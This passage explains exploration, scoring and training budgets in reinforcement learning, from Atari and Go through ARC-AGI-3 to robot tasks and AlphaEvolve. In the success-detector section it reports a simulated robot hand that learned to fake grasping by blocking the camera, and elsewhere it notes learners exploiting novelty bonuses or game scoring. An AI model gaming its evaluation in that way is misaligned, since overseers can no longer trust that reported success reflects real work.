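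A designer could reward the learner for each of the six steps, but only by knowing the route. A novelty bonus, which rewards the learner for reaching situations it has rarely seen, works without that knowledge. A typical bonus is β/√N, where N is the number of times the learner has seen the situation and β scales the bonus.

Counting is difficult when almost no screen repeats exactly. Marc Bellemare and colleagues at DeepMind solved this in 2016 with a model that estimates how probable each screen is, given the screens so far. If the model gives a screen probability ρ before it appears and ρ′ after one more appearance, then

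N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

behaves like a count. For a screen that made up 3 of the first 100 frames, a model that simply used frequencies would have ρ = 3/100 and ρ′ = 4/101, and the formula gives exactly 3. A better model also gives partial counts to screens that merely resemble earlier ones. With this bonus, DQN reached 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level within 50 million frames, compared with two rooms without it. After 100 million frames it averaged about 3,400 points.

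Yuri Burda and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found a simpler measure of novelty in 2018. A network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The second network's errors are small for familiar kinds of screen and large for new ones, so the error can serve as the novelty bonus. Their system averaged about 8,200 points after roughly two billion frames.

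These bonuses lack the form that guarantees the best policy stays the same, but they shrink as screens become familiar, so they distort the task less over time. They can still attract a learner to the wrong things. For example, a learner that gets a bonus for failing to predict the next screen can keep collecting it forever by watching a television that shows random static.

### Returning before exploring

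A fading bonus can also fail because the learner forgets how to get back. Suppose it explores part of one corridor, then turns to a second. By the time it finishes there, the bonuses at the entrance to the first corridor are gone, so nothing leads it back through the familiar part to the unexplored end. Even if it sets off in the right direction, the random moves meant for exploration may kill it on the way.

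*Go-Explore* (2019) introduced a method that avoids both problems by returning to a stored situation first and exploring only from there:

1. It shrinks every screen to a tiny greyscale image and treats screens with the same image as one place.
2. For each place, it stores the best known route and a saved state of the game.
3. It picks a place, favouring those it has rarely visited, loads the saved state and plays random moves.
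4. It stores any new places and any better routes to old ones.

This phase doesn't need a neural network. It helps with the whole pyramid in the same way that starting each life at the furthest step would help with the first room. But a stored sequence of moves works only if the game responds the same way every time, so a second phase uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that can cope with random disturbances. Training starts near the end of a route and moves the starting point back as the policy improves, like hiding more and more steps of a worked solution.

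Go-Explore averaged over 43,000 points when it used only the screen to tell places apart. The average rose above 650,000 when its designers defined places by the explorer's position, the room, the level and the keys collected. An improved version in *First return, then explore* (2020) averaged about 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million.

Saved states don't explain all of this. UCT, a search method that also tries out moves in the simulator, scored zero on the game, and another planner, FMC, reached 5,600. *Go-Explore* discusses a learner that remembers novel states and returns to them with a trained policy, but that learner scored only about 1,000. One likely reason is that it compared pixels to decide whether it had reached a remembered state, so the enemies had to be in nearly the same positions as before.

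A later version of Go-Explore uses a trained policy to return to earlier states instead of loading them from a save. Losing a life doesn't lower the score in this game, so the policy learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster. It often reached the treasure room with no lives left, where a bug in the Atari software then kept it from reaching the next level. To avoid this, the researchers ended each trial at the first death. They also had to handle the score counter, which resets to zero when it gets too high, because no earlier learning system had scored enough to run into that problem.

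### Agent57 and the cost of experience

*Agent57* (2020) describes a DeepMind system that beat the usual human baseline on all 57 games in the standard Atari set without loading saved states. The system trains a family of policies, some rewarded mainly for novelty and others mainly for points. The policies also differ in their discount factor, γ, so some are trained to give distant rewards more weight. A separate selector learns which policies are doing well in the current game and uses them more often.

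This variety helps in Skiing, where the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end of a run. Agent57 scored −4,203, slightly better than the human baseline of about −4,337. The three other agents in the same comparison scored between −14,576 and −24,271.

| Method | Average on Montezuma's Revenge | Frames of experience | Help beyond the screen and the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0 | 200 million | None |
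| DQN with pseudo-counts | about 3,400 | 100 million | Novelty bonus |
| Prediction-error bonus | about 8,200 | 2 billion | Novelty bonus |
| Agent57 | about 9,400 | 90 billion | Novelty bonus |
| Go-Explore, screen only | over 43,000 | billions | Saved states |
| Go-Explore, game knowledge | over 650,000 | billions | Saved states, and the explorer's position, room, level and keys |

Agent57 trained on 90 billion frames per game, or about 48 years of continuous play. Its score on Montezuma's Revenge was about twice the human baseline but less than 1% of the human record, so "human-level" is a modest standard in this game.

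Better algorithms have reduced the experience needed to learn Atari games. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced MEME, which passed the human baseline on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. In Alien, MEME scored 41,049 points after 200 million frames, while Agent57 averaged 3,094 after a billion. But more experience can still lead to a higher final score. Agent57 reached 252,890 points in Alien after 90 billion frames, about three times MEME's score after one billion. MEME's results also varied widely in some games. In Bank Heist, it averaged 87,793 points with a spread of plus or minus 104,612.

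### Why self-play works in Go and chess

A beginner earns no points in Montezuma's Revenge, however long it plays. In self-play, the learner plays against a copy of itself. One side can win even when both play almost at random, and each side's chance of winning stays near one half as both improve.

The rules also provide a perfect simulator. A program can work out the exact position after any sequence of moves without playing them in a real game. AlphaZero uses this to look ahead. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and a prediction of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. At each step of the search, the program follows the move with the highest value of

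Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average predicted result after that move, P is the probability the network assigns to it, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has visited the position, and c sets how much the search explores.

Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times and c is 1. The network gave move A a probability of 60%, and after 80 tries A's average result is 0.10. It gave move B only 10%, but after five tries B's average is 0.30. The formula gives about 0.17 for A and 0.47 for B, so the search tries B next. If B keeps doing well, it will get most of the visits.

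During training, AlphaZero ran 800 such simulations per move. It then trained the network to match the search's visit counts, so if B got 600 of the 800 visits, the network's target for B was 75%. These targets give the network something to learn from at every move, although the score comes only at the end of the game. The improved network makes the next search better. The results of finished games train the prediction, which stops the network and the search from drifting into shared errors.

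According to DeepMind's 2018 paper in *Science*, AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess in nine hours and 140 million games of Go in 13 days. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate the games and 16 newer ones to train the network. A person who played ten games of Go a day for 50 years would play 182,500, and AlphaZero played about 770 times as many. Against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six. Its successor, MuZero, matched its performance without being given a simulator for its search, because it learned from experience to predict the consequences of moves.

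Self-play can leave weaknesses that a copy of the learner never exploits. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against KataGo, a Go program that also learned largely through self-play. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against versions of KataGo that were stronger than any human, mostly by leading it to misjudge large circular groups of stones. The attacker otherwise played poorly and lost to amateurs. People could learn the method too, and one strong amateur used it to beat a KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games. A huge number of trials against well-matched opponents had produced play far above human level, but that play was still unreliable in unusual positions. This weakness appeared on the ordinary board, so it is separate from the proofs about perfect play on growing boards.

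### Diamonds in Minecraft

In Minecraft, a player needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. To make one, the player must first cut wood, make a table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone, make a stone pickaxe, then find and smelt iron. Diamonds are usually deep underground. Every world is different, so a program can't memorise a route as it could in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge.

Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that their system DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in *Minecraft* without human examples or a sequence of easier tasks. DreamerV3 uses its experience to train a *world model*, a network that predicts the result and reward of each action. It then trains its policy on short sequences imagined by the model, so each step in the real game can contribute to many practice steps. A critic network estimates the rewards that would come after each sequence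 ends.

DreamerV3 had some help in Minecraft. In each trial, it received one point the first time it obtained each of 12 items, from a log to the diamond. The researchers took these 12 stages from the game's known recipes. Simple commands replaced the menus for making tools, and blocks broke much faster than usual because a policy that chooses actions partly at random rarely holds down one button for hundreds of steps. Several other learning algorithms with the same rewards got as far as the iron pickaxe but never found a diamond.

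Each DreamerV3 run lasted 100 million steps, nearly two months of play at normal speed. Every run found diamonds, but in only a small share of trials. An experienced human player typically needs about 20 minutes to find one. In late 2025, Hafner and colleagues published a successor, Dreamer 4, which practised only inside its world model. Instead of training in the real game, it learned from recordings of human play, which DreamerV3 had not used. It obtained diamonds in just under 1% of trials.

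### NetHack

NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, has proved harder than Minecraft. To win, a player must go down about 50 levels, fetch an amulet and bring it back up, which usually takes tens of thousands of turns. The dungeon is different in every game, death is permanent, and there are more rules for combining objects than most players could discover by themselves.

At a 2021 NetHack competition, programs with handwritten rules clearly beat the learned ones, and no program of either kind came close to winning the game. NetHack has an exact score and runs very fast, which should suit reinforcement learning. The learned programs struggled partly because players earn points for killing monsters and collecting gold, so a policy can raise its score on the first few levels without learning what it needs further down.

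The learned programs improved when they first learned from examples. In 2024, Maciej Wołczyk and colleagues took a network that had imitated the competition's best handwritten program and trained it further with reinforcement learning. With ordinary training, it lost skills for deeper levels while practising on the early ones. With a method that preserved these skills, its average score with one type of character rose above 10,000 points, about double the previous best for a neural network, though it was still far from finishing the game.

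Language models have been trained on guides to NetHack, so they may not need to discover its rules by playing. Yet in BALROG, a set of game tests from late 2024, the best model achieved less than 2% of the possible progress in NetHack. It could often state a rule correctly, such as that eating rotten food is dangerous, and then break it during play. Stating the rules and following them can therefore be separate skills. The result is weak evidence of what a current model could do, because the models of 2026 are much stronger than those tested.

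### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games from 2026 that does not tell players the rules or the goal. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Players can press a handful of keys, undo a move or select a cell, and the game waits for each action. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that the designers avoided text, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games so that players would have to find out how each game works by trying things.

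The score measures how few actions this takes. If people typically need h actions to finish a level and the AI system needs a, it gets

min(1.15, (h/a)²)

for the level. This is how *Schema* (2026), which tests another system on the games, states the rule. The foundation's own formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, although its text gives a maximum of 115%. A system that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. In official tests, the level ends once the system has used five times the human number.

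Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so a system that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. An extra cap prevents unusually fast play on early levels from making up for unfinished ones.

Blind search does badly under this rule. The foundation checked that random play would not finish any level after the first within a million steps. The first levels are deliberately easy tutorials, and random play wins one of them once in 355 attempts. Later levels combine what the earlier ones taught, so the designers have already divided the learning into stages.

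People can play these games without preparation. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation included only games that at least two of them finished. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that everyone can solve all of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

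### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

The official scores come from 55 games that the foundation keeps private. At the release in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July.

Five days later, OpenAI argued that the test setup was holding its models back. A *harness* is the software that shows a model the screen and passes its chosen action to the game. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and short notes. The harness also deleted the oldest entries once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material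 instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much text. The public games are easier than the unpublished ones, so this does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken Opus 5. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, told the technology news site The Decoder that different companies can use different settings if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

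In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's newest model with two harnesses. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
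| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. Even its lowest score with the adapter was far above 62.7%, so remembering its own reasoning helped more than reasoning longer before each move. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even in games they solved.

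A newer result adds little. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes a system that uses Claude Opus 5 to write an explicit program for each game's rules. It scored 100 on 23 of the 25 public games and at least 97.6 on the other two. In 22 of the games, however, the scored attempt followed earlier sessions in the same run, so the system had already seen the game. Astra had also already scored 100 on the public games with the adapter.

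### Few trials after long training

DQN made about 50 million decisions while learning a single Atari game. The system in *Algebraic World Model* used 24,604 actions, including exploration, for all 25 ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, or about 1,000 per game. The comparison is inexact because Atari games require quick reactions and ARC-AGI-3 waits for the player, but that difference can't fully explain a factor of 50,000.

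The newer systems get more out of each trial. If a block stops at a wall, a player considering possible rules can discard every rule that would have let it through. DQN makes a small change to its value estimates from the same event and needs many more examples. Astra kept notes in a compact notation of its own, recording object positions, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned. In a separate test where it could run code, it built a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for moving guards, and compared their predictions with what happened on screen.

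OpenAI says that models are not told how they will be scored and cannot see their score during play. They see only the screen and which level they are on. They keep what they learn about a game in their notes and reasoning, and the score measures how well this worked but is not a reward that drives the learning.

That skill came from earlier training, which may have involved a huge number of scored trials on other tasks. The foundation argues that reasoning models do well where they have enough background knowledge and training can use exact feedback. It suspects that developers trained earlier models, deliberately or not, on puzzles similar to those in the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks. The Decoder considers targeted training data and reinforcement learning plausible reasons for Opus 5's jump, but Anthropic has not explained it. If companies trained their models on thousands of similar games,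 the quick learning in ARC-AGI-3 comes partly from long training on similar scored tasks. The unpublished games still require the model to apply that training to rules it hasn't seen. A harness built for one set of games doesn't guarantee that the model can do this. With one such harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

The scoring rule also counts only actions in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that it penalises exploratory actions heavily but does not count the computation between them. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

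## Robots and other physical tasks

ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule penalizes exploratory actions. Exploration is harder for a robot even without such a rule, because its actions take real time and can break things. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess. A robot that took 200 seconds to fold a shirt would need about 280 years for the same number of attempts. A thousand robots could finish in a little over three months, but someone would have to crumple a shirt before each attempt.

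### What a game provides for free

A game program can instantly return the figure to its starting square. When a robot fails to plug in a cable, the cable may fall, and a person or a specially programmed motion has to put it back before the next trial can begin. Exploration is also riskier for a robot because a random push can bend the pins of a circuit board, while a random move in the room game only wastes a time step. Engineers therefore often put a controller between the policy and the motors to limit how hard the arm can press.

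The score is also harder to get. Software has to determine whether the plug is in using only camera images and other sensor readings. Many developers train a *success detector*, a network that judges from images whether the task is complete. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, built a separate detector for nearly every task. They steered the robot by hand to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which took around five minutes. The detectors were generally right more than 95% of the time.

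A success detector that judges each trial once, at the end, and is right 95% of the time is nearly useless at the start of training, when the policy rarely succeeds, but very good near the end. If the policy succeeds in 10 of 1,000 trials, the detector will reward nine or ten real successes and about 50 failures, so about five out of six rewards will be mistakes. If the policy succeeds in 900 trials, the detector will reward about 855 real successes and only about five failures.

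A learner can also find behaviour that fools the judge. In a 2017 experiment by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and chose the ones that looked more like grasping an object. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to grasp it.

### Judging a folded shirt

Most people can tell at a glance whether a shirt is properly folded, but it is hard to write a program that can. A program could check that the shirt's outline is a rectangle of the right size, but a robot could pass this test by stuffing the sleeves underneath or folding the shirt inside out. Extra rules could deal with sleeves and collars, but towels have neither and socks have to be paired, so each would need different rules.

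In the P versus NP objection, checking a result is easier than finding one. With laundry, folding and checking are both easy for people but hard to program.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence dealt with this by using human raters. In *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the raters judged each attempt on several measures of quality, and the researchers combined these judgments into a single verdict of success or failure. For T-shirts and shorts, the robot had to take one item from a basket, fold it and stack it within 200 seconds. In a stricter version, the collar also had to be centred and face up. An earlier policy often failed that version, although a shirt with its collar facing down might pass a looser test.

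A person's verdict works well as a score, but people can judge only hundreds of shirts, not hundreds of millions.

### Training in simulation

A simulator removes most of these difficulties. It can run many trials at once, reset them instantly and compute the score from its own records. But its physics is never exactly right, and a policy that does well in simulation may depend on the errors.

*Domain randomisation* addresses this by varying the physics between trials. If engineers don't know how slippery an object is, they train the policy on a range of friction values that they hope includes the real one. The policy has to work across the whole range, which can make it more cautious than necessary. For example, it may grip every object as firmly as the most slippery one requires.

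The best-known early success was a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained the hand's policy only in simulation. They started with a single version of the physics, and an algorithm widened the range of each property, such as the cube's size, whenever the policy performed well at the edge of the current range. The policy also had a memory and showed signs of adapting to the physics it encountered during an attempt, which is useful if the real hand differs from every simulated one.

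OpenAI estimated the simulated experience at about 13,000 years. The real hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the scramble took 15 turns to undo, and in 20% when it took 26, the hardest case. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to turn them without dropping the cube. If every turn were equally likely to succeed, a 20% success rate over 26 turns would mean about 94% per turn, so a hand can be quite good at each step and still usually fail at a long task.

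### The drone racer Swift

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes a racing drone called Swift. Its designers instead measured how the simulator differed from reality and corrected it.

The track had seven gates and a lap of 75 metres. In simulation, the policy earned reward for getting closer to the next gate, keeping it in the camera's view and flying smoothly, and lost 5 points for a crash. This reward was dense and easy to compute because the simulator always had the positions of the drone and the gates. Training took 100 million steps, or 50 minutes on an ordinary workstation. At 100 steps per second, a real drone would have needed more than 11 days in the air.

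The researchers then flew the real drone for about 50 seconds while external cameras recorded its exact position. They found two kinds of error:

- The drone's estimate of its own position drifted, partly because its camera images blurred at high speed. These errors varied from flight to flight, so the researchers built a statistical model that generated new, realistic examples of drift.
- The drone accelerated differently from the simulated one. These errors were mostly repeatable, so the researchers predicted each one from the five most similar moments in the recorded flights.

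They added both corrections to the simulator and trained for another 20 million steps. In simulated tests with noisy position estimates or more realistic aerodynamics, three alternatives without these corrections, including one trained with randomised physics, could not complete even one lap. Racing at the limit of what a drone can do probably leaves little room for the caution that randomisation encourages.

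Swift then raced three human champions, who had practised on the track for a week. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race was half a second faster than the best human one. Winning 15 of 25 races supports calling Swift "champion-level" but doesn't show that it is better than the champions, since a pilot only as good as its opponents would win at least 15 about a fifth of the time.

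Of the ten races Swift lost, it lost four by colliding with its opponent, four by hitting a gate and only two by being slower. Its policy received no information about the other drone, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind. Swift had not been trained to recover from a crash, and its gate detector could fail if the lighting changed. Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots* reports that Guido de Croon, who wrote a commentary for *Nature*, similarly thought that wind, changing light and less clearly marked gates would all be serious challenges.

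### Why cloth is harder to simulate than flight

Swift's policy receives the drone's position, velocity and orientation as 15 numbers. Describing a shirt as a grid of 50 by 50 points, each with a position and a velocity, takes 15,000 numbers. The shirt's layers also touch, slide and stick to one another, and each contact affects what happens when the robot pulls on a sleeve.

Small simulator errors matter less in flight. If a simulator gets the drag slightly wrong, the real drone ends up slightly off course, and the policy can correct this a moment later. Walking involves contact, but only between the robot's feet and the ground, and a robot that slips a little can often recover with its next step. But when a robot inserts a memory card into a slot, a small error can make the card jam. A policy that learned from a simulator with the wrong friction may have learned the wrong movement entirely.

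Contact is easier to handle when it is brief and there is plenty of data about it. In table tennis, the ball usually touches only the table and the racket, and every rally provides more measurements of both kinds of contact.

### Ace, a table tennis robot

Ace is a robot arm with eight joints, built by Sony AI. In April 2025, it won three of five matches against elite amateurs with more than ten years' experience, according to Walia (2026), in *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*. It lost both its matches against players from Japan's professional leagues. Those results appeared in *Nature* a year later. By December 2025, Ace had won one of two further matches against professionals, as Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players* reports.

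Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace won matches against seven of eight professionals between February and April 2026. These later results come from Ace's developer and have not been peer reviewed.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Ace's win rate | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano (women's) | 5 | 100% | Yes |
| Kihara (women's) | 13 | 100% | Yes |
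| Shiomi (women's), two sessions | 32 | 75%, then 100% | No |
| Nagao (women's) | 195 | 100% | No |
| Ryuzaki (men's) | 99 | 33.3% | Yes |
| Okano (men's) | 179 | 100% | No |
| Igarashi (men's) | 211 | 50% | Yes |
| Ono (men's) | 296 | 0% | No |

Miu Hirano, who has won two Olympic silver medals, guessed after losing to Ace that it might rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. The results against men suggest that 50th is too generous. All the opponents were playing Ace for the first time, and people might do better once they knew how it plays. Some games ended 11–10, although the international rules require a two-point lead, so the matches seem to have used a shorter format.

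Ace learned its rally play by reinforcement learning in simulation. In *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026) measured how each joint responded to commands, including the delay, and built this into the simulator. Three other models predicted the ball's flight, its contact with the table and its contact with the racket. Each combined physics equations with a learned correction, and Sony AI improved all three with data from the 2025 matches.

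The team also needed to know how professionals play. In simulation, Ace practised returning shots from a collection, and a collection from weaker players didn't include the shots that professionals hit. The team could get those only by having Ace play professionals, then adding their shots to the next round of training. The new shots gave Ace less time to react, so the team added a reward for moving towards the hitting position early.

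Ace's serves came from a separate search through possible movements. The team tested candidates in simulation with many slightly different ball tosses, and fewer serves failed on the real robot as a result. *Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm* (2026) reports that Ace won between 51.5% and 58.7% of points on its own serve in April 2026. Professionals typically win about 53%. The comparison is rough because most points continue after the serve, so a player who is better in rallies also wins more points when serving.

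Ace can now hit the ball about as fast as its professional opponents, but it still can't match their most extreme spin. More training may not fix this, because the spin a racket can produce depends partly on how quickly the arm accelerates. Between the two sets of matches, Sony AI also fitted stronger motors to two joints and removed more than 4 kg from the robot.

Learning the game on a real table would have been much slower. According to *Biologically Inspired Event-Based Perception and Sample-Efficient Learning for High-Speed Table Tennis Robots* (2026), one earlier project used about 50,000 interactions to learn to return balls accurately. Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage than Ace. *Diff-Muscle* (2026) mentions a system that let a Unitree G1 humanoid hit several balls in a row, which is still far from winning a match.

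### Learning on the real robot with human corrections

When a simulator isn't good enough, the robot has to practise on the real task. HIL-SERL, a method from Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, makes this practical by having a person help throughout training.

The person first gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then makes its own attempts, and the success detector gives a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. If the robot gets stuck or is about to do something harmful, the person takes over with a hand-held controller and then gives control back. The learner updates its policy using equal amounts of data from the person and from the robot's attempts. The person intervenes often at first and less as the policy improves.

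The learner estimates the value of each action from the rewards that follow, whereas an imitator treats the human movements as correct. The learner can therefore find a faster movement than the one the person showed. Later rewards count for less, so training favors faster movements. Robots trained this way took an average of 5.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.6 seconds for those trained by imitation.

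| Task | Training time | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% |

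Each success rate comes from 100 trials. A robot that failed 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 100, so a 100% rate means very reliable rather than infallible. For most tasks, the imitation policy had as many demonstrations and corrections as HIL-SERL. For the whip and pan tasks, where a person can't easily intervene, it learned from 50 demonstrations for the whip and 200 for the pan.

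These training times allow far fewer trials than are typical for Atari games or Go. At the trained policy's speed of 4.8 seconds per card, the robot could make about 1,100 attempts in 1.5 hours, even without breaks to reset the scene. Human help makes so few trials sufficient. Luo and colleagues removed the demonstrations and corrections on three tasks, and the robot never succeeded at any of them. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it always flipped the object in the pan, inserted the card 48% of the time and never fitted the dashboard panel.

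Corrections have the same effect as starting an Atari trial at the furthest point reached so far. A robot that jams the card would otherwise fail the trial and learn nothing about the steps that follow, but if a person frees the card, the robot can practise those steps too. If the person keeps finishing the task, however, the robot overestimates the value of the situations just before the person steps in, which can make training unstable.

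HIL-SERL learns narrow skills. For the memory card task, the robot usually starts with the card already in its gripper. To assemble a whole IKEA shelf, the researchers joined three separately trained policies with programmed movements, and the robot succeeded in all ten trials. The policies could recover when someone moved the target or forced the gripper open, but *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) notes that methods of this kind do not explicitly handle changes in the scene's appearance.

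Human help is still standard in newer work. *ReF-HIL* (2026) tests a method for making better use of human corrections on five tasks. Training for each task starts with 20 successful demonstrations, and a person corrects the robot as it learns.

### Physical Intelligence's RECAP

RECAP, the method that Amin and colleagues used for laundry, starts from a much more capable policy. Their model, π∗0.6, takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for two robot arms. It first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations covering many tasks and kinds of robot, and then on demonstrations of the particular task. After that, it improves through practice:

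1. The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an operator watches and takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A second network learns to predict how much longer the task will take from any moment. An attempt that will end in failure counts as taking extremely long.
3. These predictions give each action an advantage, as a critic's do. If the network predicts 60 seconds left, and ten seconds later it predicts 40, the robot has saved ten seconds compared with the prediction, so its advantage is +10. If the second prediction is 70 seconds, the advantage is −20.
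4. The policy trains on all the recorded actions, each with a label saying whether its advantage was above a set threshold. When the robot later works on its own, its input contains the label for a positive advantage, so it produces the kind of action that went with that label.

Failed attempts remain useful because the policy learns which actions to associate with the negative label. The method also avoids the policy gradient, which needs the probability of each action, a value that models like π∗0.6 don't readily provide. The operator's corrections always get the positive label, which assumes that the operator is always right.

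Physical Intelligence tested RECAP on laundry, on making espresso with a commercial machine and on assembling cardboard boxes for a factory. All the results are the company's own. RECAP more than doubled successful completions per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model before it practised on the robot. The final success rate was near or above 90% on every task except the varied laundry.

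For espresso, most of this gain must have come from speed. Halving the failure rate from 20% to 10% would raise successes per attempt by only an eighth, so doubling successes per hour requires much faster attempts. Speed is useful in a café, but getting faster is different from learning to make coffee, which the model could already do from demonstrations.

The experiments also show how much robot time practice can take. For T-shirts and shorts, the robots made 300 attempts without corrections in each of two rounds, and completions per hour rose by 50%. For boxes, each round required 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. With a limit of ten minutes per box, one round could take up to 160 hours of robot time. Box completions per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

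Varied laundry remained the hardest task. The robot practised on 11 kinds of item, and the researchers tested it on button-up shirts, one of the most difficult. Even after training, it succeeded less than 90% of the time. In the stricter collar test, it reached 97% after two rounds of 600 attempts, but it always folded the same orange T-shirt from the same starting position. A household has too many combinations of garments and starting positions for a robot to practise each one 1,200 times.

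### What limited each robot

People can do nearly all of these tasks, so good solutions exist and can be found with a feasible amount of practice. Depending on the robot, the main difficulty came from the score, the simulator, the number of trials or the starting policy.

| Robot | Main limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rubik's cube hand | Simulator | 13,000 simulated years led to only 20% success on the hardest scrambles |
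| Swift | Simulator | Alternatives without its measured corrections failed to complete a lap in realistic tests |
| Ace | Simulator | Its practice shots had to come from matches against stronger players |
| HIL-SERL | Starting policy | Success was zero on all three tasks tested without human data |
| π∗0.6 on varied laundry | Number of trials | A large gain on one shirt in one position took 1,200 attempts |

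Ace was also limited by the strength and weight of its arm, which better training could not change. Trials are scarce for π∗0.6 partly because a person has to score every attempt. Amin and colleagues also say that their method explores very little and relies on chance variation and human corrections to find new solutions. More trials alone might therefore not be enough for it to learn to fold a garment that the starting policy never folds correctly.

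HIL-SERL's detectors were imperfect and did not reward partial progress, yet its robots became very reliable once a person had shown them how to begin. A detector that scored folded shirts as accurately as a human rater would let laundry robots practise overnight without anyone watching. The robots would also have to learn to crumple the shirts again before each new attempt, but that is much easier to do and to check.

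## Mathematical problems that are easy to check and hard to solve

A computer can check some mathematical answers exactly and with very little computation, whereas a laundry robot still needs people to judge its folded shirts. If a problem is unsolved, nobody can show the machine a worked solution. Unsolved problems with an exact verifier are therefore the most direct test of whether a machine can learn whatever can be scored.

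### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, looks for solutions by rewriting computer programs over and over. The user describes the problem in ordinary language and supplies a first program, which *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes as typically a naive solution. The user also writes an evaluator, the program that computes the score. The system then runs a loop, which both *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe:

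1. It picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them into a prompt for a language model.
2. The language model writes changed versions of them.
3. The system runs the new programs, and the evaluator scores the results.
4. The highest-scoring correct programs join the collection, and the loop starts again.

A system that kept only its best program could get stuck on an early idea that leads nowhere. AlphaEvolve therefore maintains several separate populations of programs, or keeps good programs of different kinds, such as short and long ones.

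In Wei's example of packing eleven hexagons into a larger one, a program might output the position and angle of each small hexagon. A slightly tighter packing gets a slightly better score, so the loop gets useful feedback from the first round.

Levin's universal search also looks through programs, but it spends time on every short one, and most of those are gibberish. A language model mostly writes programs that make sense. The model doesn't change during the loop, so the loop searches for one good answer rather than training the model, and the next problem starts with a new collection.

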